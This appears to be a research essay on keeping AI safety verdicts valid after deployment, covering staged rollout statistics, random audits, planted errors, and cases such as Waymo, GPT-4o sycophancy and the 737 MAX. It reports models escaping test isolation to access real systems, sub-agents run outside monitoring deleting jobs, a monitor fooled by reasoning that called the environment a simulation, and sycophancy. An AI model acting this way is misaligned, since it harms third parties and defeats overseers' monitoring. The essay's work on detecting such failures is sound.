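Only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, and they did not clearly beat either alternative. The April version shows that the method can improve, but it is weaker evidence of what a company would have known before release. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing all three stages, since a reader who saw only the middle row would think the older tests had performed much worse.

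When a verdict may change behaviour, the evaluator should fix in advance both the failure rates and the response they expect to the verdict. They could make one forecast for a general release with light review and another for a limited release with careful review. After release, the evaluator scores the forecast whose conditions were closest to what the company did. That way, the evaluator doesn't look alarmist if the company heeds a warning, because the warning was about a release that never happened.

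Freezing the parts of the forecast separately also helps the evaluator see why it was wrong. If harm is twice the forecast because people delegated twice as much work, the evaluator needs a better estimate of how people respond to the verdict. If people behaved as expected but the agent failed twice as often, the tests were unrealistic.

### Systems that keep learning after release

These methods assume that people keep using the same system the evaluator tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains how that assumption fails if a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, keep changing during use. In one example, a coding assistant learns that users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, so it gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. When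 the article appeared in January, the most advanced models did not yet learn this way at scale.

The article treats stored memories as a smaller problem, because a developer can delete a document but can't reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. But a system with fixed weights can still become less safe, because some agents rewrite their own notes, rules and reusable skills after each task. *SEABench* (2026) compares agents that do this with otherwise matching agents that don't. In one case, the agent that had changed itself disclosed unnecessary access information, while its unchanged counterpart did not.

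Changes to the weights can add up. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) measured the safety of models before and after they trained on data they had generated themselves. All of them became less safe, and in a test that tracked safety step by step during training, it kept falling.

A favourable verdict could speed up this kind of change. If people stop correcting an agent because they trust it, and the agent treats the lack of correction as approval, it will learn mistakes that a careful user would have pointed out.

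The evaluator therefore needs to test an agent that has already been at work for some time. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) offers a starting point by measuring how often attacks succeed before and after an agent builds up memories of past tasks. To test the effect of the verdict, the evaluator could run one copy of the agent for several simulated months with careful users and another with users who approve almost everything. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) tests learning, not safety, but the evaluator could borrow its method of changing the subject, the way of working or the environment partway through a series of tasks, as might happen when a trusted agent moves to a new department.

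The evaluator should give each later version the same tests as the version it originally approved. If learning raises the failure rate by 3% a week, comparing each week with the last probably won't reveal the increase, even though the rate will double in less than six months.

Testing can itself change a system that learns. The Oxford Martin article warns that the model may learn to pass evaluations instead of becoming safe. The evaluator can avoid much of this by testing a copy and then discarding it, as long as the results don't go into later training.

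The article also suggests logging what the model learns and requiring a new evaluation once it differs too much from the version that passed. "Too much" is hard to measure, because two versions could answer almost every question alike and differ only in whether they delete a customer's data when a command fails.

### Conditions nobody has seen yet

Replaying conversations is useful mainly because the conversations really happened, and tests of future use lose that strength. The simulation also becomes less believable as it moves away from ordinary chat. When coding tasks were replayed, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. Kovařík and colleagues point out that all testing assumes that behaviour in the test is evidence of behaviour in use, and that assumption is weakest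 for conditions the evaluator had to invent.

Results from extreme settings can also be hard to interpret. Astra behaved slightly better with a one-year budget, which might mean that it respected warnings more. But OpenAI notes that the model also spent less simulated time on those tasks, so it may have tried less.

A trial can't reproduce some of the conditions a verdict will create. A trial with twenty teams can show how people behave after hearing a favorable verdict on an agent, but the rest of the company is still checking the agent's work and may catch what those teams miss. The trial can't show what happens when every team checks less at once, when attackers notice how many people now depend on the agent, or when users connect it to a tool that doesn't exist yet.

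## Widening deployment in steps

To find out what happens when every team relaxes at once, or when attackers take an interest, a company has to let more people use the system. It can limit any damage by expanding use in steps, using evidence from each group of users to decide whether to admit the next. The evaluator then has to work out how much additional use a clean record supports.

### What a clean record rules out

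Suppose an agent completes n runs without a failure, the runs are independent, and each has the same chance p of failing. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)^n. A failure rate is hard to believe if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the highest believable rate is the solution of:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

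Ten thousand runs without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000. At a million runs a day, that is up to 300 failures a day. The true number could be zero, but few people who read "10,000 runs, no failures" would guess that it could also be 300.

The bound is higher still if the runs aren't independent. If testers wrote 100 tasks and ran each one 100 times, and the agent always does the same thing on the same task, then n is really 100 and the bound is 30,000 failures a day. The bound also doubles if testers notice only half of the failures.

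### Failures too rare to test for

Some failures have to be much rarer than this. American and European aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that nobody could establish that complex software fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. A system can be much worse than required and still pass any test its developer can practically run. Software with ten times the permitted failure rate would get through a million hours, more than a century, without a catastrophe 99% of the time. Software that met the requirement would do so 99.9% of the time,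 so a clean record barely distinguishes the two. Adding evidence from the system's structure, its past improvement and good engineering practice supports a stronger claim than testing alone, but still not one failure in a billion hours.

Self-driving cars have a similar problem. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that they would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than the average American driver. Someone who was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than the average American driver would still need 69 million miles without a death.

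Many of a coding agent's failures are common enough to test for. If the agent does something harmful once in 100,000 actions, the problem will almost certainly show up within a million actions. But releasing the system in steps is a poor way to look for a catastrophic failure that must not happen even once, because the company would learn about the danger only when the catastrophe happened.

### How one step supports the next

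Early use is most informative about large mistakes in the safety argument. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) gave an example in which engineers claim that a system has a 1 in 10 million chance of a mishap per mission, but there is a 10% chance that their argument is wrong and the real figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance of a mishap is then about 1 in 1,000 per mission, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

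A clean record reduces that doubt quickly. A system with a 1 in 100 chance of a mishap per mission would complete 500 missions without one less than 1% of the time, so after 500 clean missions the overall estimate falls to about 1 in 135,000. But if the engineers' mistake had left the chance at 1 in 100,000, those 500 missions would barely help reveal the mistake.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini turned this reasoning into a method for expanding a fleet of vehicles. They calculate how much longer the fleet can run with, say, a 95% chance of no mishap. The answer depends on how confident the evaluator was beforehand that the system had no dangerous fault. In case it does have one, they assume the failure rate that makes the prediction most pessimistic, which is low enough to have given the system a fair chance of a clean record so far but high enough to make a mishap likely soon.

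| Confidence beforehand that there is no dangerous fault | Further use supported, as a multiple of clean use so far |
|---|---|
| 7% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 92% | 5 |
| 95% | 100 |

An evaluator with 90% confidence can extend use by a factor of five rather than three by accepting a 94% chance of no mishap instead of 95%. In the last row, the clean record adds almost nothing because the evaluator was already 95% confident before any vehicle had driven.

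The upper rows are more realistic for an AI agent. Bishop and colleagues think high confidence that a system has no faults is plausible for a simple safety device in a closed environment such as a mine, but generally not for the complex, machine-learned software that drives a car on public roads. The same doubt applies to a language model with access to a company's files. Bishop and colleagues suggest claiming instead that the failure rate is too low to matter over the next period. This claim is easier to defend if the period is short.

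A growing fleet also uses up its allowance faster. With a constant fleet and a multiple of five, one clean year supports five more. If the operator has been adding vehicles at a steady rate and keeps doing so, one clean year supports about a year and a half more. In one of their examples, five vehicles run for two years without a mishap, which supports ten more years at that size. If the operator then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the allowance lasts about ten months. If the operator instead adds three a month for the first year, the allowance never falls below about 15 months.

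All of this requires that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Bishop and colleagues state this condition and note that driving in summer is a poor guide to driving in winter. Some methods for carrying evidence across a change rely on the change being an improvement, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes. But after a favourable verdict on an AI agent, people tend to use it in riskier ways.

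### When later users are less careful

Suppose an agent has performed a million actions for its first users without a serious failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate is at most about 3 per million. If nothing else changes, the company should allow for up to 6 failures on average in the next 2 million actions, or 30 in the next 10 million.

But the first users were careful. They volunteered, knew the agent was new, and read most of what it did. Suppose a trial shows that serious failures are four times as likely to get past people who have heard that the agent is safe. The upper bound for later users is then 12 per million, so the 30 failures become 120.

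Another way to put this is that a million clean actions by careful users are worth only 250,000 by later ones. The evaluator can use this to choose the size of the next step:

largest next step = failures the company can accept × clean actions so far ÷ (3 × how many times riskier the new use is)

If the company can accept 6 failures, the formula gives 500,000 actions instead of 2 million. If that step also produces no failures, the company will have evidence equivalent to 750,000 actions by later users, and the next step can be 1.5 million actions as long as those users' habits stay the same.

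People's habits may change, since each step without a failure gives them another reason to relax. The table compares a single fourfold rise in risk with a fourfold rise at every step, assuming no failures occur.

| Step | Largest step if risk rises once | Largest step if risk rises every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 1.5 million | 375,000 |
| 3 | 4.5 million | 281,000 |
| 4 | 13.5 million | 211,000 |

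In the last column, the permitted steps shrink even though the agent has a perfect record. With a limit of 6 failures, each clean step triples the evidence, so the steps can grow only if the risk per action rises less than threefold each time. A fourfold rise at every step is probably too pessimistic, because people can reduce their checking only so far. But a company that measured the change in behaviour only once, at the start, wouldn't know which column applied.

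The company can reduce the initial gap by choosing the first users at random instead of taking volunteers. It should also set a minimum duration for each step, because busy agents could perform 500,000 actions in an afternoon, long before anyone's habits had changed.

### When to stop

After a failure that it can undo, such as a broken test file, the company can reasonably continue with a smaller next step. One failure in n actions raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. In the first column of the table, one failure during the first step would cut the second step from 1.5 million actions to about 950,000.

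For severe harm, one failure should usually halt expansion until somebody finds the cause. In the method of Bishop and colleagues, a single mishap invalidates the safety case, because the case depended on there being no fault. They consider this appropriate early on. If a car is supposed to have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, the chance of one in the first 100,000 kilometres is at most about 0.1%, so an accident that early is a strong sign that the estimate was wrong. Later, when even an acceptably safe fleet will have had some accidents, the evaluator needs ordinary accident statistics instead.

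Fixing the fault doesn't automatically make the old evidence valid again. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine-learning systems may move the failure rate up and down without clearly improving it. After a repair, the evaluator should check that the fault is gone and nothing else has become worse, then start again with a smaller step.

The company should also pause after a clean step if people's behavior has changed more than it assumed. If the calculation allowed for a fourfold rise in risk and reviewers are now missing six times as many planted errors, the next step is too large, regardless of how many failures have been recorded.

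### Forecasting failures nobody has seen yet

The rule of three counts only whether each run failed, so it ignores near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use them in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model's answers vary, so it may refuse a question once but give a harmful answer on one attempt in 10,000. They estimate this chance for each query in a small sample, then use the ten riskiest queries to forecast how risky the worst query will be in a much larger sample. Deployment simulation, by contrast, counts the misbehaviour that appears in its sample.

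The forecast works because the worst query's chance of causing harm tends to grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises. If that chance is 1 in 10^x, x shrinks by about the same proportion with each tenfold increase in queries, which is a third in this invented example.

| Queries | x | Chance of harm from the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
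| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

An evaluator who asked each of 1,000 questions once would probably see no problems, but the first two rows are enough to predict problems in the last row.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and on questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their wider tests of the worst misuse query, the method's forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A low forecast gives a developer false reassurance. Most of the misuse tests measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes less computation than judging full answers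 but is less realistic.

The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the sampled ones. Jones and colleagues did not test cases where this assumption fails, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that users may take a model into new settings. A favourable verdict encourages users to try those new settings. The forecast is therefore more trustworthy over one step than over a whole release. The company can repeat it with each new group's queries. Jones and colleagues make a similar proposal, to run it continuously during deployment.

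### Waymo's move onto freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has widened its service by area and by type of road. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. In those figures, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes causing injury, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death, than comparable human drivers.

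An outside study also found a large advantage. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. The advantage varied widely by city. *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (Axios, 2026) reports a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Someone who expected the Phoenix result to hold in San Francisco would have predicted 24 crashes for every 100 by human drivers, but the study found 65.

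CBT News notes that the study covered 2021 to 2024. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, after years of testing on freeways. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that a federal recall report in June described more than a dozen such incursions. Waymo made changes and began gradually restoring the rides in late July.

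On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every market. The department pointed out that the cars had entered construction zones again after the corrective measures in May, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions.

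The good crash record is compatible with the ban. A car that drives into a closed work zone without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash count, and an average over millions of miles can hide a weakness in a situation that few of those miles include. If one freeway trip in 1,000 meets an active closure, 100,000 clean trips include only about 100 closures, and by the rule of three the cars could still mishandle up to 3% of closures. An evaluator moving from one kind of road to another should count encounters with the new hazards rather than miles.

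The software also changed along the way. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that earlier versions drove. The return to freeways in July was in effect a new step with a new system, and the earlier clean miles were weak evidence that the repair would work.

This case shows one advantage of dividing a release by conditions. The regulator could close the freeways to Waymo's cars while the company kept providing more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. It isn't a clear example of a reflexive verdict, because nothing suggests that public trust made the cars worse at recognising construction zones.

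### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, because it was sycophantic. The update flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it came to be released.

OpenAI's offline tests of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and the small number of users who then tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' positive response. It started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the model's sycophancy was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the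 time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

A larger trial would probably not have prevented this. The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so the flattery could count in the update's favour. Ten times as many users would have given OpenAI a more precise measure of how much people liked the answers, but no measure of flattery. The rule of three doesn't help either, because a trial can have no recorded failures simply because nobody has defined what counts as one.

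OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes to the model, including one that rewarded answers users had marked with a thumbs-up, had each looked beneficial alone but may have made it sycophantic when combined. Good test results for each change were therefore weak evidence about the combined update. Similarly, testing light review and long sessions separately can miss the danger of having both.

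People's use of ChatGPT had also changed. OpenAI wrote that many more people were asking for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus of its safety work. Flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine than to someone choosing a title for a presentation. Growing trust in ChatGPT probably contributed to the increase in personal requests, though OpenAI did not measure how much.

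Expanding from a small trial to all users in about a day also left almost no time to learn from the users added along the way. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over expert testers' doubts even when user trials look good, and that it plans to add an opt-in early testing phase in some cases. Volunteers who know they are testing a model may be good at spotting a fault like this one, but they are less useful for estimating how often it will harm people who trust the model and aren't looking for faults.

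## Keeping monitoring informative after trust rises

Once everyone has the system, a company depends on monitoring to check whether the safety verdict still holds. But trust also changes the monitoring. Suppose an AI agent causes 100 incidents in a quarter and reviewers detect half of them, so the company records 50. Managers find this acceptable, move some reviewers to other work and let people give the agent longer tasks.

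| | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Share detected | 50% | 20% | |
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 30 | −40% |
| Undetected incidents | 50 | 120 | +140% |

The agent appears 40% safer in the company's records, which seems to justify cutting review again. If incidents then rise to 200 and detection falls to 10%, the company records only 20. This can continue until an incident is so large that people notice it without monitoring.

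The number of recorded incidents is the number that occur multiplied by the share detected, so it can fall because fewer incidents occur or because a smaller share is detected. To tell which, the company has to measure either the number of incidents or the share detected separately.

### Random audits

The most direct method is to audit a fixed share of sessions every month, say 1%, however good the recent record is. A random number generator picks the sessions after the agent has finished, so neither the agent nor its user can take extra care for the audit. The auditors examine each session in depth without knowing what the ordinary reviewers concluded. They can also investigate other sessions that look suspicious, but they should leave those out when estimating how often problems occur, because they aren't typical.

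A company may reasonably want to audit risky work more often. It then has to weight each incident by the inverse of the chance that an audit would include it, so an incident counts as five where auditors examine one session in five and as a hundred where they examine one in a hundred.

| Type of work | Sessions | Share audited | Incidents found | Estimated incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live databases | 10,000 | 20% | 12 | 60 |
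| Everything else | 990,000 | 1% | 3 | 300 |
| Total | 1 million | | 15 | 360 |

Databases account for 80% of the incidents in the raw count but 17% in the weighted estimate. The estimate of 300 incidents in ordinary work is very uncertain because it is based on three findings. Its 95% interval runs from about 60 to 880, so the company might move some audits from databases to ordinary work to narrow it.

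Weighting can't correct for sessions that had no chance of an audit. A commentary on Anthropic's August risk report (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes an agent that started sub-agents outside the company's monitoring. One of them deleted many computing jobs, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record. An auditor therefore needs a list of everything that ran, from a source such as the computing bill, to compare with the list of sessions available for audit.

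### A comparison group

The company can also keep some teams, picked at random, under the old level of review. Suppose that for the same amount of work, these teams have 130 incidents in the second quarter and detect half of them, or 65. Their recorded incidents have risen 30% since the first quarter, while everyone else's have fallen 40%. Both groups use the same agent for similar work, so a better agent can't explain the difference.

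Auditing both groups at the same rate would also show that the teams with lighter review have 150 incidents, 20 more than the comparison group, presumably because nobody corrected some mistakes early. Each group also has 30 extra incidents that probably come from the longer tasks.

A small comparison group takes a long time to reveal a change. If the whole company has about 150 incidents a quarter, a tenth of its teams would record six or seven, and chance alone could easily produce a 30% rise from five. The group's reviewers may also have heard the favourable verdict and started skimming. The company therefore has to check that these reviewers still catch as much as they used to, as well as keep the old review schedule.

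### Planted cases and airport screening

The company can check whether reviewers still catch errors by planting harmless ones in the agent's work. Someone prepares mistakes that resemble real ones, inserts them at random times, records where they are and removes any that reviewers miss. Reviewers know that some errors are planted but not when to expect them. Anthropic planted errors once per session in its study of 1,053 testers, but after a release the company needs to keep planting them.

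The company can use the share of planted cases that reviewers catch to estimate the real number of incidents. If reviewers catch 20 of 100 planted cases and record 30 incidents, there were probably about 150. But with 100 planted cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 13% to 29%, which puts the number of incidents between about 100 and 230. That range is too wide for the company to rule out that nothing had changed. With 400 planted cases and the same catch rate, the range narrows to about 125 to 185.

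Airports have used this method for years under the name threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener then learns whether they caught it, and the airport records hits and misses even though real bombs almost never appear.

Real threats are easier to miss when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, 2005), volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2013) reports that 125 new American screeners also detected threats better when threats were common. After a period in which half of the simulated bags contained a threat and the screeners got feedback on every answer, they did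 better on the next set of bags, where threats were rare again, than they had at the start.

That experiment tested a burst of practice rather than images scattered through a working day, but it suggests that planted cases can improve attention as well as measure it. The company then has to keep planting errors. If it stops after one week, that week's catch rate will probably be higher than the rate in the months that follow.

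Wolfe's earlier laboratory work also found that people miss rare targets mainly because they become less willing to report them, not because they become less able to see them. Planted cases may therefore lead reviewers to object to harmless work more often, so the company should record false alarms as well as catches.

Planted cases also need to vary. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger, 2005) recommends a large library of images representative of what screeners have to find, and pooling results to get enough data on each person. If a company always plants the same misspelt file name, its tests will soon measure how well reviewers remember that name instead of how well they find problems.

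### How many audits it takes to notice a doubling

Suppose an agent used to cause an incident in 1 of every 1,000 sessions, and the company wants to know if that rate doubles. In 10,000 randomly audited sessions, it would expect 10 incidents at the old rate and 20 at the doubled rate. Both counts vary by chance, so the company needs a threshold, and 16 works well. Auditors would find 16 or more incidents only about 5% of the time at the old rate, but 84% of the time at the doubled rate.

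The same calculation applies to other rare incidents, as long as the company audits enough sessions to expect 10 at the old rate.

| Old incident rate | Audits needed | Time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 250,000 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 million | 25 million hours |

These figures assume that the company knows the old rate exactly and that auditors recognise every incident. If the company has to estimate the old rate from an earlier set of audits, it needs about 18,000 audits in each period for a rate of 1 in 1,000. If auditors recognise only half of the incidents, it needs twice that number.

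Automated auditing could make the third row affordable, but more spending wouldn't solve the problem in the last row. Even if software read all 100 million sessions perfectly, the company would learn of the doubling only after about 20 severe incidents. For such harms, the company needs evidence from events that precede them.

Blocked attempts are one source of information about rare harms. If a barrier stops 99 of every 100 dangerous actions, a severe harm that occurs once in 10 million sessions comes from attempts that occur once in 100,000. A log can count those attempts automatically, and a doubling in their rate would show up within about a million sessions. But this works only while the barrier still stops 99%, so somebody has to keep testing it.

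### Tests that everyone believed were isolated

Developers test a model's hacking skills in practice environments that are meant to be cut off from the internet. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from such tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the environments, and neither company knew that a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

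Trust in the isolation had weakened the other protections. Anthropic was running the models without the safeguards it puts on released products so that it could measure what they could do, which it wrote is safe only if the environment is properly contained. The models were also told in their instructions that they had no internet access, which made it easier for them to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

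Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had relied mostly on the test environment being set up correctly, when it needed several protections. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

The isolation was faulty from the start, so the verdict was wrong before anyone acted on it. But because people believed nothing could get out, they had little reason to check, and the resulting clean record supported their belief. No complaints arrived to contradict it either. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the July disclosure hadn't noticed the activity.

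OpenAI broke the loop on 21 July by disclosing that its own models had escaped a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and started reviewing old transcripts. By 24 July it had found the three incidents, in 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. The earliest dated from April.

A modest random audit would probably have missed them. Auditing 1% of those runs would have given about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and auditing 10% would have given a 47% chance. A 95% chance would have required auditing about 39% of the runs, or 55,000. The affected runs each lasted at least 10 hours. But someone could have found the open connection before the tests began by trying to reach a harmless outside address.

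The first review was incomplete as well. It relied on an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts and missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic reported in September that it had come across these in August while gathering material for METR, and that they contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude read the 9.2 million (about 2%) that this first pass picked out. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

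Anthropic also ran its monitors on transcripts of the first three incidents to see whether the monitors would have detected them. The table shows the results for its offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the event, and for auto mode, which blocks actions as they happen.

| Model in the incident | Actions the offline monitor flagged | Actions auto mode would have blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 1% | 66% |
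| Opus 4.7 | About 50% | 55% |
| Internal research model | Some, after the model noted the harm in its reasoning | 7% |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident even if it had covered every run. The model's written reasoning described the environment as a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. But for the internal research model, the reasoning revealed the incident. A company should therefore test its monitor both with and without the reasoning, using real past incidents as planted cases.

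Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier also reacts when a model unexpectedly gets internet access. Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents when the company later checked them. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

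It also asked outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, have the model try to break out under close supervision, and monitor the model's actions and network traffic throughout. Prompts should now say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old wording was a declaration that the environment was safe, and a model that trusted it had less reason to be careful.

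Further investigation then found more problems. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported four more kinds of unintended behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic considered them much less severe and said the known cases had minimal real-world impact. In a simulated version of the tests, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. But because the number of disclosed problems rose from July to October, someone who looked only at disclosures might have concluded that the models were getting worse. A company that improves its monitoring should expect its record to look worse for a while, and should say so beforehand.

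A quick search gives other developers little reassurance. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. That result is useful, but Anthropic's initial scan missed an incident.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi used the incidents to question Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would catch a model that repeatedly tried to cause harm. Anthropic had found these cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, so it might miss the next ones too. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's argument was about internal use, which it monitored more closely than tests run with partners. But Anthropic hadn't known about the gap in its tests, so it should base its confidence about coverage elsewhere on checks like those above.

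### What permanent monitoring costs

Auditing costs less money than it first appears, because precision depends mainly on the number of sessions audited and hardly at all on their share of the total. Ten thousand random audits detect a doubling in the rate of problems equally well whether there are 1 million sessions or 100 million. A company whose use grows tenfold can let the audited share fall as long as the number of audits doesn't. But it shouldn't cut the number because recent audits found little. Automatic filtering also saves money. In Anthropic's search, Claude had to read only 2% of the transcripts.

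Staff time is harder to find. In the spring, before the incidents came to light, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. Even then, it overlooked the evaluations. A company under more commercial pressure might not sustain such an effort for long, which is a reason to give the audit team its own budget.

Privacy is a more serious objection. In a random audit, somebody may read the work of a customer who has done nothing wrong, including passwords, medical details or unreleased plans. The company can reduce the intrusion by having software read the work first, removing names, and showing a person only the relevant part. It can also mostly audit its own staff's use, although staff may supervise agents differently from how customers do.

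Deleting transcripts quickly protects privacy, but it makes later review impossible. Anthropic found the January incident about seven months later, and a company that deleted everything after 90 days would never have found it. As a compromise, a company could delete conversations early and keep a simpler log of commands and network connections for longer. That log would have recorded a connection to the internet, but probably not why the model made it.

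Reviewers' attention may limit monitoring more than anything else. Suppose a monitor checks 1 million sessions, of which 10 are harmful. It flags 9 of those and 1% of the harmless ones, so reviewers get about 10,000 false alarms and 9 correct flags. A reviewer who dismisses every flag without reading it will be right 99.9% of the time.

Something like this seems to have happened in Anthropic's training. Automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but in some cases human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A company can also plant known problems among the flags and count how many reviewers dismiss. If they dismiss many, adding another monitor won't help, because they will dismiss its flags too.

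## Writing limits, expiry dates and triggers into the verdict

Monitoring can show that use has moved beyond what the evaluator tested, but somebody still has to act on the finding. Unless the response is agreed in advance, people who already depend on the system will have to choose it. A verdict should therefore state its validity range, the deployment conditions under which the evidence supports it. It should also state what would end the verdict, who checks for that, and what happens next. Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can go wrong without such limits.

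### How the 737 MAX outgrew its safety assessment

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down in some manoeuvres by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In the early design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

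Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major" and kept that rating. "Major" ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", the two categories that require a detailed analysis of possible causes. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), in its final report on Lion Air Flight 610, found that Boeing's simulator tests for the rating had never covered the full 2.5 degrees. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the tests had also left out the false sensor reading that could activate MCAS, so the test pilots never faced the alarms that accompany such a reading.

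The US Transportation Department's inspector general (2020) reported that flight-test staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they did not. In the same month as the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing's safety argument relied on pilots reacting to a fault within seconds, but most of them didn't know that MCAS existed.

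Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 after one faulty sensor repeatedly activated MCAS, and 189 people died. An FAA analysis that December estimated that the fault could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix it (House transportation committee final report, 2020). The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people.

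If the original rating had applied only "up to 0.6 degrees, at high speed", it would have lapsed in March 2016. A new assessment might still have gone wrong, because Boeing would probably have made the same assumptions about pilots. But it would have let one group consider the larger movement, the single sensor and the missing training together. The December analysis also shows that a warning does little good if nobody acts on it.

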